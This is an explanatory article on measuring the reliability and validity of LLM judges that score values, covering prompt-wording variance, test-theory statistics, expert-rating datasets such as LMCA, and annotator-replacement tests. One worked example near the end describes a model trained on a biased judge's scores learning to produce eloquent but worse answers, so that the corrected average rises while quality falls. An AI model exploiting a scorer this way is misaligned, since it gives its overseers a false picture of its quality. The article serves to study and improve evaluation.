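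Usami and colleagues also built answers that contained between zero and five required points, to find the smallest improvement each judge could detect. When one answer had one more point than the other, Llama chose it in 61% of comparisons and the 32B Qwen model in 94%. They then told the Qwen model to declare a tie unless the answers differed in more than wording or style. Its unwarranted preferences disappeared, but it now chose the answer with one extra point only 50% of the time and declared a tie the rest of the time. The stricter instruction made the judge require a larger difference before stating a preference, but did not make it better at detecting differences.

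The rates come from old models and ten artificial tasks, so they will not carry over to a current judge. The procedure could carry over, because a researcher can write versions of the plain answer with one, two or three useful elements. The judge's scores would then show whether it notices an additional overlooked option, provided people agree that the addition is an improvement.

### The scale and the judge model

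Yes/no verdicts can look more stable than they are, because verdicts with only two options often match by chance. In the tests by Subasic and colleagues, verdicts were identical across wordings on 32% of items with yes/no scales and on 14% with longer scales. After correction for chance, yes/no verdicts were slightly less stable than verdicts on longer scales, with a kappa of 0.21 compared with 0.28.

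The unstable coherence ratings in *JudgeSense* suggest that a longer scale has its own problems. Coherence results were still the least stable after Bellibatlu and colleagues collapsed the five ratings into two categories, so the number of options cannot be the only cause. Coherence was also the only criterion rated on that scale, so it is hard to tell whether the rating format or the vagueness of "coherence" caused the instability.

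Changing the judge model can affect a score as much as changing the text. *CyclicJudge* (2026) split the variance in scores for five models' open-ended answers into parts due to the question, the particular answer and the judge, plus a remainder. Differences between judges accounted for 18% to 29% of the variance, and for Gemini's and Claude's answers they accounted for more than differences between questions did. Upgrading a judge can also make new scores less comparable with older ones. Subasic and colleagues found that GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 agreed well on objective tasks (kappa 0.82) but poorly on the quality of summaries (kappa 0.25).

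Good results on other benchmarks are also a weak reason to choose a judge for scoring values. Norman and colleagues ranked their 21 judges on three benchmarks, and some judges' ranks differed by as many as 14 places from one benchmark to another.

Judges sometimes agree closely. In *What Users Leave Unsaid* (2026), four models from OpenAI and Google scored 250 answers to questions about images, with an agreement statistic of 0.867, where 1 is perfect. But the researchers had drawn equal numbers of answers from each fifth of the score range. Developers usually have to compare answers of similar quality, which are harder to agree about than a mixture of terrible and excellent ones.

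### What averaging can remove

Generalizability theory, a method from educational testing, estimates how much each source of variation contributes to a score and how much averaging would help. Researchers have long applied it to essay marking, and *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (2025) extends it to human and LLM raters of a Chinese-language exam. For a value judge, one can score every response under several wordings of the instruction, with several samples per wording. The generalizability coefficient is then

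G = V(response) / [V(response) + V(response × wording) / w + V(residual) / (w × s)]

where w is the number of wordings and s the number of samples under each. V(response) is the variance between responses in their average scores, which is what the researcher wants to detect. V(response × wording) is the variance that arises because different wordings favour different responses. One wording might favour the plain answer because it mentions "options", and another the eloquent answer because it mentions "reflection". V(residual) is the remaining noise, mostly from sampling.

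Suppose the three variances are 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20.

| Design | Calculation | G |
|---|---|---|
| One wording, one sample | 0.50 / (0.50 + 0.30 + 0.20) | 0.50 |
| One wording, ten samples | 0.50 / (0.50 + 0.30 + 0.02) | 0.61 |
| Five wordings, two samples each | 0.50 / (0.50 + 0.06 + 0.02) | 0.86 |

The last two designs both need ten calls to the judge for each response. Resampling one prompt shrinks only the residual. The wording error stays at 0.30, so G cannot rise above 0.50 / 0.80, or about 0.63, however many samples the researcher takes. Ten wordings with one sample each would give a G of 0.91, slightly higher than five wordings with two samples each, but a researcher needs at least two samples per wording to estimate the two kinds of error separately.

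G measures how well the average scores distinguish responses from one another. A wording that raises every score by one point doesn't change G, because the ranking stays the same. If a response has to reach a fixed pass mark, that shift matters, so the denominator should also include the variance between the wordings' average scores.

The variance in scores due to prompt wording also differs between tasks. *Knowledge without Wisdom* (2026) compared three common prompting strategies across several judge models and concluded that the prompt contributed little variance relative to other sources. A designer therefore has to estimate this variance for each new value. Averaging scores across wordings does not remove any bias that all the wordings share.

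### Why a reliability figure may describe the answers

Some reliability statistics need only one pass of one judge over a set of answers, with no human labels. Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, shows that these convenient statistics can say very little about the judge. The main example is the Kuder–Richardson coefficient, or KR-20, which applies when a judge marks each response as meeting or not meeting K criteria:

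KR-20 = K / (K − 1) × [1 − Σ pⱼ(1 − pⱼ) / s²]

Here pⱼ is the share of responses that meet criterion j, and s² is the variance of the total scores. The coefficient is high when responses that meet one criterion also tend to meet the others.

Zhu built 210 short answers to 15 science questions. Each question had ten criteria, and each answer was built to meet a random selection of them, so the correct verdicts were known without human annotation. Where an answer left out a criterion, it sometimes included a related sentence that did not meet it. Claude Haiku 4.5 judged the answers and returned usable verdicts for 180 of them. It was wrong on 4.72% of criteria, almost always because it gave credit for something absent. For example, it credited an answer about refrigerators for mentioning an expansion valve that the answer never mentioned.

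KR-20 was 0.5223 on the judge's verdicts and 0.5231 on the correct verdicts. A perfect judge would therefore also get 0.52, so that figure can't be read as the judge's reliability. The two values are this close partly by chance, because the judge's errors clustered in a way that raised the coefficient. If the same number of errors had been scattered at random, KR-20 would have averaged 0.470.

In Zhu's simulations, KR-20 depended strongly on how much the answers differed in quality. With the judge's error rate fixed at 4.72%, KR-20 was 0.01 when all the answers were equally likely to meet any criterion and 0.68 when they ranged from very poor to very good. A judge with a 10% error rate got almost the same KR-20 (0.451) as a judge with a 20% error rate scoring a more varied set of answers (0.457).

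KR-20 cannot isolate the judge's effect on the scores because the judge never changes. One judge with one prompt produces a table of verdicts, with a row for each response and a column for each criterion. The variance in that table splits into differences between responses, differences between criteria, and a residual. The judge's errors are mixed into all three. If a judge marks every criterion as met because an answer is eloquent, the error looks like a real difference between responses. It can also raise KR-20, so a biased judge may appear more reliable.

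The other two statistics that Zhu examines are useful for questions about the set of criteria, but neither gives the accuracy of the judge's pass/fail decisions, although both can look as if they do. With a pass mark of five criteria, the judge's decisions matched the correct ones 92.8% of the time. The dependability index, a ratio of squared distances from the pass mark, was 0.600 for the judge and only 0.543 for the correct verdicts. Livingston–Lewis accuracy treats the ten criteria as a sample from a larger pool and estimates how often a decision would match the result on the whole pool. It was 0.812 for the judge and 0.781 for the correct verdicts.

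Zhu tested one judge, and the answers to a question reused the same sentences, so the task was closer to spotting sentences than to assessing an argument. The algebra behind the objection does not depend on either choice. The same algebra applies to the generalizability coefficient, which has the variance between responses in its numerator. If the responses in the worked example were more alike, with a variance of 0.10 instead of 0.50, the coefficient for the same judge with five wordings and two samples each would be 0.10 / 0.18, or 0.56, instead of 0.86. The wording variance would still be 0.30, and it is the more informative number to report about the judge.

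According to Zhu, a claim about the judge itself needs either correct verdicts to compare with or deliberate variation in the instruction. Correct verdicts rarely exist for values, so a study usually has to vary the instruction. Zhu outlines a study that would score 210 responses under three wordings and shows by simulation that it can detect wording effects even in a judge that always gives the same score to the same prompt. But three wordings are too few to estimate reliability precisely. For that judge, the reliability coefficient averaged 0.865 but ranged from 0.67 to 0.99 across the middle 90% of simulated studies.

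### Separating the judge from the text

Item response theory, which testing organisations use to separate a student's ability from the difficulty of the questions, offers another way to study wording. Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, treat the text as the student and each wording of the prompt as a question. The probability that text j gets a score of at least k under wording p is

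P(score ≥ k) = 1 / (1 + exp[−αₚ(θⱼ − βₚₖ)])

Choi and colleagues used the original prompt and three small variations of it, with typing errors, extra line breaks or synonyms. The statistical model estimates the quality of the text, θⱼ, from the judge's own scores and holds it constant across wordings. Each wording has its own αₚ, which sets how sharply scores respond to quality, and its own thresholds βₚₖ, which set how good a text must be to reach each score.

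They derive two measures from this model. Prompt consistency compares how tightly texts with the same score cluster in quality under each wording, and should vary by less than 10%. Marginal reliability is the share of variance in the quality estimates that reflects differences between texts:

ρ = variance of estimated quality / (variance of estimated quality + average uncertainty of the estimates)

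Choi and colleagues ask for at least 0.7. None of the seven judge models met both standards on every criterion. On the helpfulness of chatbot responses, the criterion closest to a value objective, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o met both standards, while the other five models' scores varied too much between wordings.

In a test on dialogue replies, more detailed instructions generally improved prompt consistency, although Llama 4 Scout became less consistent on naturalness. Moving from a 3-point to a 5-point scale raised marginal reliability, which then exceeded 0.9 for nearly every judge and criterion. A 7-point scale brought no consistent further gain.

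Zhu credits this study with varying the prompt but objects to how it interprets marginal reliability (ρ). Choi and colleagues write that a judge with a low ρ "lacks fundamental capability to serve as a judge". But ρ has the variance between texts in its numerator, so it falls when the texts are similar, whatever the judge's ability. One of Choi and colleagues' results seems to support Zhu. When judges had to decide whether dialogue replies were understandable, all seven had a ρ between 0.34 and 0.53, though most did well on other criteria for the same replies. Perhaps nearly all the replies were understandable, so a yes/no verdict could reveal little difference between them.

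### Logical consistency

Scores can also contradict one another. A model might assign a 30% chance to the lecturer discovering the cheating, and a 40% chance to the lecturer discovering it and failing the friend. These can't both be right, because the second event requires the first. We can detect this error without knowing either true probability, so consistency is a useful test when there is no answer key.

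ACCoRD (Assessment of Consistency in Conceptual Reasoning Domains) applies this test to philosophy, AI futurism and similar subjects. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) describes it as one of the index's three benchmarks. Separate instances of a model give probabilities or preference orderings, and the benchmark checks whether the answers satisfy constraints such as P(A) ≥ P(A and B). Models generated nearly 14,000 constraints of 18 types, and an automated process checked them. The researchers then checked and approved 567 by hand, and only these count towards the index. As of August 2026, the best models were still well below perfect consistency.

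Cooper and colleagues treat inconsistent answers to a set of questions as a good sign that we should not, by default, trust the model's reasoning about them. ACCoRD tests a model's own beliefs and preferences, but similar constraints apply to a value judge. If it prefers the plain answer to the eloquent one, and the eloquent one to a third, it should prefer the plain answer to the third. If it scores the eloquent answer higher when it sees each answer alone, it should not choose the plain one when it sees both.

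A single violation may be sampling noise, since two instances can give different estimates of the same probability. Violations that persist after averaging over samples and wordings are more serious, because they suggest that the judge has no single ordering of the answers. Passing is weaker evidence that the judge measures the intended value, because a judge that always ranks answers by eloquence would also satisfy every one of these constraints.

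## Agreement with expert raters

Researchers can check whether a consistent judge also ranks answers correctly by comparing its scores with expert ratings, the scores that people with recognised competence in the subject give under the same rubric. One of the most careful comparisons so far concerns philosophical arguments. Argument quality is not a value objective, but deciding whether an objection damages an argument takes some of the same skill as deciding whether an answer helps a student think about a friend who cheated.

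### Rating objections instead of conclusions

*A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld et al., 2025) introduced the dataset now known as LMCA (Language Model Conceptual Argumentation), which covers subjects including ethics, decision theory, philosophy of mind, politics and AI safety. Nobody can check a judge's answer on whether utilitarianism is the right moral theory, but people who disagree about utilitarianism may still agree about how good a particular objection to it is. One objection is that the theory breaks down when infinite amounts of well-being are at stake. This is a sensible reply to someone who endorses utilitarianism without qualification, but almost irrelevant to someone who has limited the claim to finite cases. LMCA therefore pairs each position text with one or more critiques, and experts rate the critiques.

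The experts rate seven dimensions from 0 to 1. Two of them are centrality, which is how much the position would weaken if the claims the critique attacks were false, and strength, which is how far the critique refutes those claims. Their product is the share of the position that the critique refutes. If both are 0.5, a reader who found the position compelling should lose a quarter of their confidence in it.

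Raters do not see where a critique came from, although some ratings predate this rule. It is also often obvious when a language model wrote the text. Rating a short critique takes about 5 to 15 minutes. By September 2025, raters had rated 951 critiques, about half of them written by models. Cooper and colleagues chose some of the model-written critiques because their best LLM judges disagreed about them, which makes the dataset harder. By August 2026, the dataset had grown to 1,461 critiques of 560 positions, with 2,140 ratings. Emery Cooper rated all but 16 of the critiques.

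### An objection that Claude Opus 4 misjudged

One position in LMCA is an argument meant to derive an "ought" from an "is", which many philosophers consider impossible. Its premises are that Aunt Dahlia believes Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline, and that everything Aunt Dahlia believes is true. The conclusion is that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline. Both premises look like descriptions, yet the conclusion is an obligation.

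The first premise only reports Aunt Dahlia's belief that Bertie has a certain obligation, and someone who thinks he doesn't have it can accept the premise. The objection in one critique that this premise already contains an "ought" is therefore mistaken. The table compares the ratings of three experts with those of Claude Opus 4, a 2025 model from Anthropic.

| Dimension | What it asks | Experts | Claude Opus 4 |
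|---|---|---|---|
| Centrality | How much do the attacked claims matter to the position? | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| Strength | How far does the critique refute those claims? | 0 to 0.10 | 0.9 |
| Correctness | What proportion of the critique is true? | 0 to 0.20 | 1.0 |
| Clarity | Can a careful reader tell what it argues? | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| Dead weight | How much of it contributes nothing to the argument? | 0 | 0.0 |
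| Single issue | Does it stick to one point? | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| Overall | How good is it as a whole? | 0 to 0.05 | 0.9 |

Claude Opus 4 matched the experts on the four dimensions that don't depend on whether the critique is right, but was badly wrong on the other three. It wrote several paragraphs of fluent analysis, in which it claimed that the first premise "smuggles in normative content". Another critique in the dataset correctly identifies the second premise as the source of the "ought". If all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true, then people ought to do whatever she believes they ought to do, so that premise is implicitly a moral claim. The experts gave this critique overall scores between 0.95 and 1.00.

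Cooper and colleagues consider this a typical failure, in which the model reaches a verdict without much thought. Examples in the prompt can prevent some of these errors by making models reason more thoroughly. The explanation in this case is clear and well organised but wrong, which is a reason to be cautious about treating a value judge's explanations as evidence for its scores.

### Two ways to measure the distance

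Cooper and colleagues' first measure, the weighted pairwise ranking error, compares only the order of the overall ratings. For two critiques of the same position, the error is zero if the model ranks them as the expert does. If the model reverses the order, the error is the gap between the expert's two ratings, and if the model rates them equally, the error is half that gap. Reversing two critiques that the expert rated 0.45 and 0.43 therefore gives an error of only 0.02. The measure averages the errors within each position and then across positions.

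In the Aunt Dahlia case, Emery Cooper gave the mistaken critique 0 and the correct one 1. A model that rated the mistaken critique higher would have an error of 1. But a model that gave the mistaken critique 0.9 and the correct one 0.95 would have no error, even though it rated a worthless critique as excellent. GPT-5 had the lowest average error on this measure, at 0.080. Claude Opus 4 had 0.099, GPT-4o had 0.146, and random ratings had 0.173.

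A second measure, the custom weighted loss, does penalise wrong levels. For critiques that are clear enough to assess, it adds up the absolute differences (Δ) between the model's and the expert's ratings:

loss = 0.5 Δoverall + 0.2 Δ(centrality × strength) + 0.1 Δclarity + 0.1 Δcorrectness + 0.05 Δdead weight + 0.05 Δsingle issue

For the mistaken critique, Claude Opus 4's loss against Emery Cooper's ratings is 0.73 (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 1.0), while its average loss over the dataset is 0.242.

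By this second measure, Caspar Oesterheld's ratings differed from Cooper's first ratings by 0.139 on average across the 209 critiques both had rated, while GPT-5's differed by 0.208. Two other raters differed from Cooper by 0.151 and 0.159 on smaller sets, where GPT-5 differed from her by 0.211 and 0.204. GPT-5, the best model of 2025, was therefore further from the main rater than her colleagues were, but not by a wide margin.

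Four to six people also rated a separate set of 52 critiques independently, then discussed them for seven to eight hours, mostly to resolve different readings of the texts. Their initial ratings differed from the final average by 0.081 to 0.127, while GPT-5's ratings differed from it by 0.169. Because the raters gave reasons for changing their ratings, the final average is probably a better standard than any one person's initial rating.

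These results call for caution for two reasons. The raters are a small group of researchers who work on similar questions, so some of their agreement may come from shared views. The critiques also contain clues to their quality. Those written by models are disproportionately weak, and the long ones that the researchers wrote themselves are almost always strong. Cooper and colleagues suspect that a judge could do well by picking up on such differences without following the arguments. Only a few frontier models achieve a lower squared error than simply giving every critique the dataset's average overall rating.

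### Results from 2026

LMCA makes up 60% of the Conceptual Reasoning Index. ACCoRD, the consistency benchmark, contributes 20%, and so does DTBench, a set of 407 multiple-choice questions about decision theory. The LMCA score now uses a different statistic. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, it is the correlation between the model's overall ratings and the experts' average overall ratings, multiplied by 100. A score of 100 would mean predicting even the noise in the human ratings, so Cooper and colleagues estimate from the agreement between experts that a perfect judge would score about 85. The ceiling for the whole index is then

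0.6 × 85 + 0.2 × 100 + 0.2 × 100 = 91

As of August 10, 2026, Claude Opus 5 had the highest score on the index, 73.6, with a margin of error of 2.1. The best scores had risen roughly linearly since late 2024, and the best LMCA scores were still well below 85. Cooper and colleagues loosely estimated that LMCA would start to saturate about a year later. Judges may therefore soon agree with these raters about as well as the raters agree with one another. But a constant shift in the scores does not affect a correlation or the generalizability coefficient, so a fixed pass mark could still give wrong results even when the judge has a high LMCA score.

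It is less clear whether judges benefit from longer reasoning. Cooper and colleagues' 2025 paper compared ten pairs of models with and without a "thinking" mode, in which the model works through a problem at length before answering. Thinking reduced the ranking error in six pairs, increased it in three and left it unchanged in one, and the differences were generally small compared with the uncertainty. For Claude Sonnet 4, the error rose from 0.098 to 0.112. The researchers' best guess was that companies train this mode mainly on mathematics and code, where a program can check the answers, and that the training does not carry over to philosophy. The 2026 results do not settle this, because every model ran at its maximum reasoning effort. Better reasoning may explain some of the improvement since 2025, but no comparison isolates its effect.

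### When a judge can replace a human rater

A developer cannot tell from figures like 0.208 or 73.6 whether a judge is good enough to use. In *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025) propose the criterion that a judge should represent the human raters about as well as one of them represents the others.

Suppose three ethics teachers give the plain answer 7, 5 and 6, and the judge gives it 6. The test leaves out the teacher who gave 7 and measures who is closer to the remaining scores of 5 and 6. The judge's root-mean-square distance from them is 0.71 and the teacher's is 1.58, so the judge wins on this answer. Repeating this for many answers gives two proportions:

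p(judge) = share of answers on which the judge is at least as close as the teacher

p(teacher) = share of answers on which the teacher is at least as close as the judge

Ties count towards both proportions. The judge beats the teacher if p(judge) is significantly greater than p(teacher) − ε, where ε is an allowance for the judge's lower cost. If p(judge) is 0.62, p(teacher) is 0.68 and ε is 0.15, the threshold is 0.53. The judge exceeds it by 0.09, so it can win despite being slightly worse than the teacher, provided that margin is statistically significant. With only 100 answers, it would not be significant.

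The test then leaves out each of the other teachers in turn and corrects for running several tests. The judge's winning rate is the share of teachers it beats, and the judge passes if this is at least 0.5. Calderon and colleagues recommend at least three raters and 50 to 100 items. In their trials, on nine of ten datasets, at least one of six models passed with at least one of the prompts.

The original test requires the same people to rate every item, which is often impractical. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes this requirement. It repeatedly draws a panel of human ratings for each item, replaces one rating with the judge's, and checks whether agreement within the panel falls by too much. By default, the replacement may increase disagreement by up to 10%. If human agreement is 0.60, disagreement is 0.40 and the limit is 0.44, so agreement has to stay above 0.56 after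 the replacement.

Omar and colleagues tested 18 models as judges on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. With a standard prompt that asked for reasoning first, judges passed in 71 of 201 combinations of judge and dataset (35%). With the best of five prompting techniques for each judge, they passed in 47%. Whether a judge passed depended mainly on the dataset.

Both tests use the available raters as the standard, so a judge can pass by sharing their taste for eloquence. Omar and colleagues advise against using their test when human agreement is below 0.2, because there is then too little agreement for the judge to preserve. That could rule the test out for some contested values.

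### A judge that passed on human answers and failed on model answers

In *BenGER*, Nagl, Mayrhofer and colleagues (2026) applied the alternative annotator test to German law exams. A good answer identifies the right legal rule, explains its elements, connects each element to the facts and reaches a conclusion. The researchers selected 45 answers, three for each of 15 tasks: one by a person working without AI, one by a person who could use it, and one by a model alone. Three reviewers graded each answer without knowing its origin, and the person who had written the task also graded the answer.

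The main judge, GPT-5.4-mini, did well on the usual measures. Its scores correlated at 0.76 with the reviewers' averages and were on average 0.01 points lower on a 100-point scale. Individual scores were off by an average of 10.8 points, but the reviewers' own scores for the same answer spanned an average of 23.9 points.

Nagl and colleagues then compared the main judge with five reviewers by measuring how far each one's grades were from the task author's. On human-written answers, the judge matched or beat three of the five, a winning rate of 0.60, and passed. On model-written answers, it beat none. All six judges in the study showed a similar drop, so the main judge's failure isn't specific to one company's model. But the samples are small. Each reviewer had graded between 7 and 21 of the answers, far fewer than the recommended 50 to 100, and the 95% confidence interval for the 0.60 winning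 rate runs from 0.15 to 0.95.

Even so, the result matters for value judges because they mostly score text written by models. Nagl and colleagues found that strong models often wrote long but shallow answers, some of more than 2,000 words, that earned at most half marks for problem depth and for applying the law to the facts. If the judge and the experts penalise this fault differently, validating the judge on human essays would not reveal the difference. The eloquent answer to the student has a similar but smaller fault.

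Other legal comparisons are harder to generalise from. *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques* (2026) compared LLM judges with one expert on 30 documents about human-rights cases. Agreement was mostly fair at best, and the confidence intervals were too wide for the estimates to be reliable. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), 26 LLM judges and three examiners graded the same 15 answers for the Thai bar exam. The judges and examiners agreed where the rules prescribed how to grade, but where the rules didn't, the examiners split and most judges sided with the majority. A developer who picks the judge with the highest agreement is therefore likely to adopt the majority's reading too.

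*LLJ Cards* warns against assuming that a judge validated in one setting will work in another. It proposes documenting a judge on five cards with 45 questions in total, covering the context, criteria, early trials, final set-up and evaluation. Some of the questions could catch a failure like the one in *BenGER*. For example, users have to state whether their test set includes hard cases and whether they report results for subgroups as well as an overall average. For a judge in continuous use, they also have to plan how to maintain it, including how often to re-evaluate it.

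### Judging without a reference answer

The judge in *BenGER* could compare each exam answer with a model solution, but value judges rarely have one. *No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) shows how much the lack of a reference answer can matter on questions that have correct answers. Finance professionals wrote 160 questions with reference answers, and the researchers added 40 mathematics and reasoning questions. Experts marked 1,200 responses by six models as correct or incorrect. LLM judges then had to choose between a correct and an incorrect response in each pair.

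The table gives GPT-4o's agreement with the experts (Cohen's kappa), depending on whether GPT-4o could answer the question itself.

| Reference in the prompt | Questions it answered correctly | Questions it answered wrongly |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.78 | 0.30 |
| GPT-4o's own answer | 0.86 | 0.16 |
| An expert's answer | 0.92 | 0.83 |

Without a reference answer, GPT-4o judged responses well mainly when it could answer the question itself. When it couldn't, using its own wrong answer as the reference made its judgments even worse, probably because it then favored responses with the same error. With an expert's answer, it judged well whether or not it could answer the question, and even a much smaller model with expert answers could outperform GPT-4o without them. Current models can answer far more questions, but they may still judge poorly on harder ones they can't answer. Claude Opus 4's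 verdict on Aunt Dahlia looks like an example, since a judge that can't find the hidden "ought" can't tell which critique has found it.

This is hard to fix for moral questions. If the judge's prompt included one excellent answer to the student, an equally good answer might lose points for giving different advice. A rubric written for the particular dilemma, as in *MoReBench*, is a partial substitute because it lists the considerations the judge should look for without requiring a particular conclusion.

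General rubrics can also help. *Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026) tested judges without reference answers on expert-graded student essays, two sets of biology tasks and attempts to get harmful output from models. Putting the whole rubric in a single prompt worked best, reducing the average error by 9 to 25 percentage points compared with baseline judges. Splitting the rubric into separate criteria did consistently worse than simpler methods. In several cases, the single-rubric judge was at least as accurate as non-expert human graders, although this comparison was a small pilot. Matching non-experts is a modest standard for a value like wisdom, because non-experts and judges may overrate the same answers.

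### Comparisons with moral philosophers

Very few studies compare LLM judges with philosophers or ethicists. LMCA covers some arguments about ethics, and *MoReBench* covers moral dilemmas. No published comparison of similar size seems to exist for wisdom or human flourishing. The flourishing benchmark gives LLM judges expert personas, but agreement among these judges would not show that real experts agree with them.

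Earlier work on argument quality used weaker models and simpler texts. In *Are Large Language Models Reliable Argument Quality Annotators?*, Mirzakhmedova, Gohsen and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 rate posts from online debates as low, medium or high on 15 dimensions. The models' agreement with three experts was moderately high on most dimensions. With the experts' definitions, GPT-3.5 gave medium ratings far more often than people did, and with simplified definitions it gave high ratings more often.

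*MoReBench* recruited 53 people with training in moral philosophy, about two thirds of them with doctorates. To test LLM judges, the researchers had two experts independently mark whether responses to 100 dilemmas met each criterion, and the experts agreed with a kappa of 0.75. The researchers then treated one expert's mark as correct for each of 7,176 verdicts and used F1 to score 12 judges against these marks. The best judges scored 76 to 77 out of 100, but these are each judge's lowest scores across five subsets of the data, so typical performance was somewhat better. A kappa of 0.75 means 87.5% agreement if "met" and "not met" are equally common. This suggests that the judges were less reliable than a second expert, though F1 and percent agreement are not directly comparable.

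A second test examines more directly whether the final score measures good reasoning. Six experts deliberately wrote poor, middling and good moral reasoning about 30 dilemmas, and the judge's scores separated the three levels. Five other experts wrote good reasoning for the opposite conclusions. The two sets of good answers averaged 0.53 and 0.55, which was not a significant difference, so the score did not seem to favour either conclusion. These results are useful evidence for construct validity, but experts who set out to write poor reasoning may simply leave out considerations, which a checklist easily detects. A harder test would use answers that name every consideration but don't use any of them in their reasoning.

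The experts in the first test checked how the judge interpreted the criteria but did not evaluate the criteria themselves. In *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, Zhu and Lazar (2026) found that 44% of the human-written rubrics break the benchmark's requirement that criteria be general. Rewriting those rubrics to meet the requirement raised the models' scores by 18.4 points on average. If they are right about the rubrics, a model's low score may reflect a narrowly worded criterion as much as a gap in its moral reasoning.

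Zhu and Lazar also had models write their own rubrics for 100 dilemmas. Claude Opus 4.6's rubrics captured 89.0% of the content of the human rubrics, GPT-5.4's captured 88.0% and Gemini 2.5 Pro's captured 83.6%. The same models' ordinary answers to the dilemmas covered only about 70%. Zhu and Lazar conclude that models can identify far more of what matters in a dilemma than they include in their answers.

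The results for small models make this conclusion less convincing. LLaMA 3.1 8B captured 86.2%, more than Gemini 2.5 Pro, and Mistral 7B, a model from 2023, captured 85.7%. Perhaps even weak models can list most of what philosophers consider relevant. Or the LLM judge that compared the rubrics may have accepted vague matches, so that a list of generic considerations scored well on any dilemma. Philosophers could settle this by checking a sample of the matches by hand.

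*Discerning What Matters* (2025) compares the moral reasoning of models with that of philosophers and lay people, but it does not test models as judges. It found that non-philosophers reasoned about new moral cases at a level comparable to that of professional philosophers. This raises the question of who counts as an expert on a value, and whether a doctorate in ethics is the right qualification for rating moral advice.

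### Correcting a judge's average with an expert sample

A developer who can't afford expert ratings for every output can still use a small sample to correct the judge's average. Calderon and colleagues cite several statistical methods of this kind. In the simplest version, experts rate a random sample of the outputs, and the developer adds the average difference between the experts and the judge to the judge's overall mean:

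corrected mean = judge's mean on all outputs + (experts' mean on sample − judge's mean on sample)

Suppose the judge's mean is 0.72 on 10,000 answers. On a random sample of 200, the judge averages 0.71 and the experts 0.55. The estimate is then 0.72 + (0.55 − 0.71) = 0.56. A constant bias does no harm, because the correction removes it. The precision of the estimate depends on how much the judge's error varies from one answer to the next:

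standard error ≈ √(variance of judge's scores / 10,000 + variance of (expert − judge) / 200)

If the judge's scores and the experts' scores each have a standard deviation of 0.25, and the difference between them has a standard deviation of 0.20, the 95% margin of error is about ±0.03. The 200 expert ratings alone would give ±0.035, so this judge adds little precision. If the standard deviation of the difference were 0.10, the margin would shrink to ±0.015.

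The correction fixes the judge's average score but not its individual scores. Suppose half of the answers are plain and half are eloquent. Experts give the plain answers 0.60 on average, and the judge gives them 0.65. The eloquent answers average 0.52 from the experts and 0.79 from the judge. The judge's overall mean is 0.72 and the experts' would be 0.56, so subtracting 0.16 from every judge score corrects the mean. The eloquent answers still score higher than the plain ones, so a model trained on the corrected scores learns to be eloquent.

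Once the model has learned this, the correction also fails for the average. Suppose nine in ten of its answers are now eloquent, while the judge and the experts rate each kind of answer as before.

| | Judge's mean | Corrected with the old sample | What experts would give |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.72 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| After training | 0.78 | 0.62 | 0.53 |

The corrected mean rises by 0.06, although the answers have become worse by 0.03. The correction uses the judge's average error on an old sample with an even mixture of answers, but the model now produces more of the kind that the judge overrates most. A change in users' questions could cause the same problem without any training. Having experts rate a new random sample of current outputs would fix the correction. In this case, it would show that the judge's average error has grown from 0.16 to 0.25.

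## Scoring values on which experts disagree

A sample of expert ratings is a weak standard for a judge when the experts disagree. Suppose one ethics teacher gives the plain answer 8 out of 9 for moral helpfulness and another gives it 4. The average is 6, but how a developer should handle the gap depends on why the teachers disagree.

### Mistakes, readings and values

The teacher who gave 4 may have made a mistake, such as skimming past the suggestion that the student talk to the friend first. The teachers may also have read the text or the criterion differently. One may read the advice to look up the course's reporting rules as a suggestion to check a fact, and the other as a hint to obey the rules. Or they may hold different values. The plain answer suggests that the student imagine the cheat as a stranger, which is useful only if favouring a friend is a bias. A teacher who believes that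 friends owe each other special loyalty may think this is bad moral advice.

Rechecking a score can correct a mistake, and clearer wording can help teachers interpret it the same way, but neither will change a teacher's view of loyalty. Averaging scores from more teachers works well against mistakes, because different people tend to make different ones. But averaging also treats the disagreement about loyalty as noise around a true score, even though the average of two moral views may be a view that nobody holds.

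The LMCA rating test gives some idea of how common each cause is. Cooper and colleagues rated 52 critiques independently and then discussed them, with instructions not to change a rating merely because others disagreed.

Some of the initial disagreement was error. Emery Cooper rechecked most of her ratings before the discussion, and their average distance from the panel's eventual average fell from 0.123 to 0.077. More than a third of the distance therefore came from errors she could correct on her own. Raters often differed widely on correctness because they had misjudged by eye what proportion of a critique's claims were true.

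Large gaps between raters' scores arose most often because raters interpreted the texts differently or disagreed about how much detail a critique needs to refute a position. Vague critiques by language models were a particular problem across the dataset. Some made a correct point and then added an example suggesting that the model had not understood it, and raters disagreed about how much credit the point deserved.

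The criterion can also be unclear. One position in the dataset is that selecting an embryo so as to have a deaf child is morally similar to deafening a newborn. One critique of it relies on a person-affecting view, on which an act is bad only if it is bad for someone. Many people find this view compelling at first, but philosophers know strong arguments against it. Raters had to decide whether "strength" meant how compelling the critique seems at first or how well it holds up against those arguments, and they did not always weigh the two the same way. A sentence in the rubric could specify how to weigh them.

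After the discussion, the vast majority of large gaps between raters had shrunk to 0.3 or less. In one case, raters largely agreed on how strong a critique was but held opposite views on whether its conclusion was true. Three large gaps remained, one of them over an interpretation that some raters still found implausible. The overall ratings for the other two critiques follow.

| Critique | Cooper | Oesterheld | Kastner | Nguyen |
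|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freedom | 0.35 | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Housing | 0.45 | 0.13 | 0.70 | 0.40 |

The first critique is of the claim that only interference by others can make people less free, so poverty never does. According to the critique, it is odd to call a person born without legs free to walk but not a person whose government removed their legs at birth. The raters differed on how compelling this intuition is.

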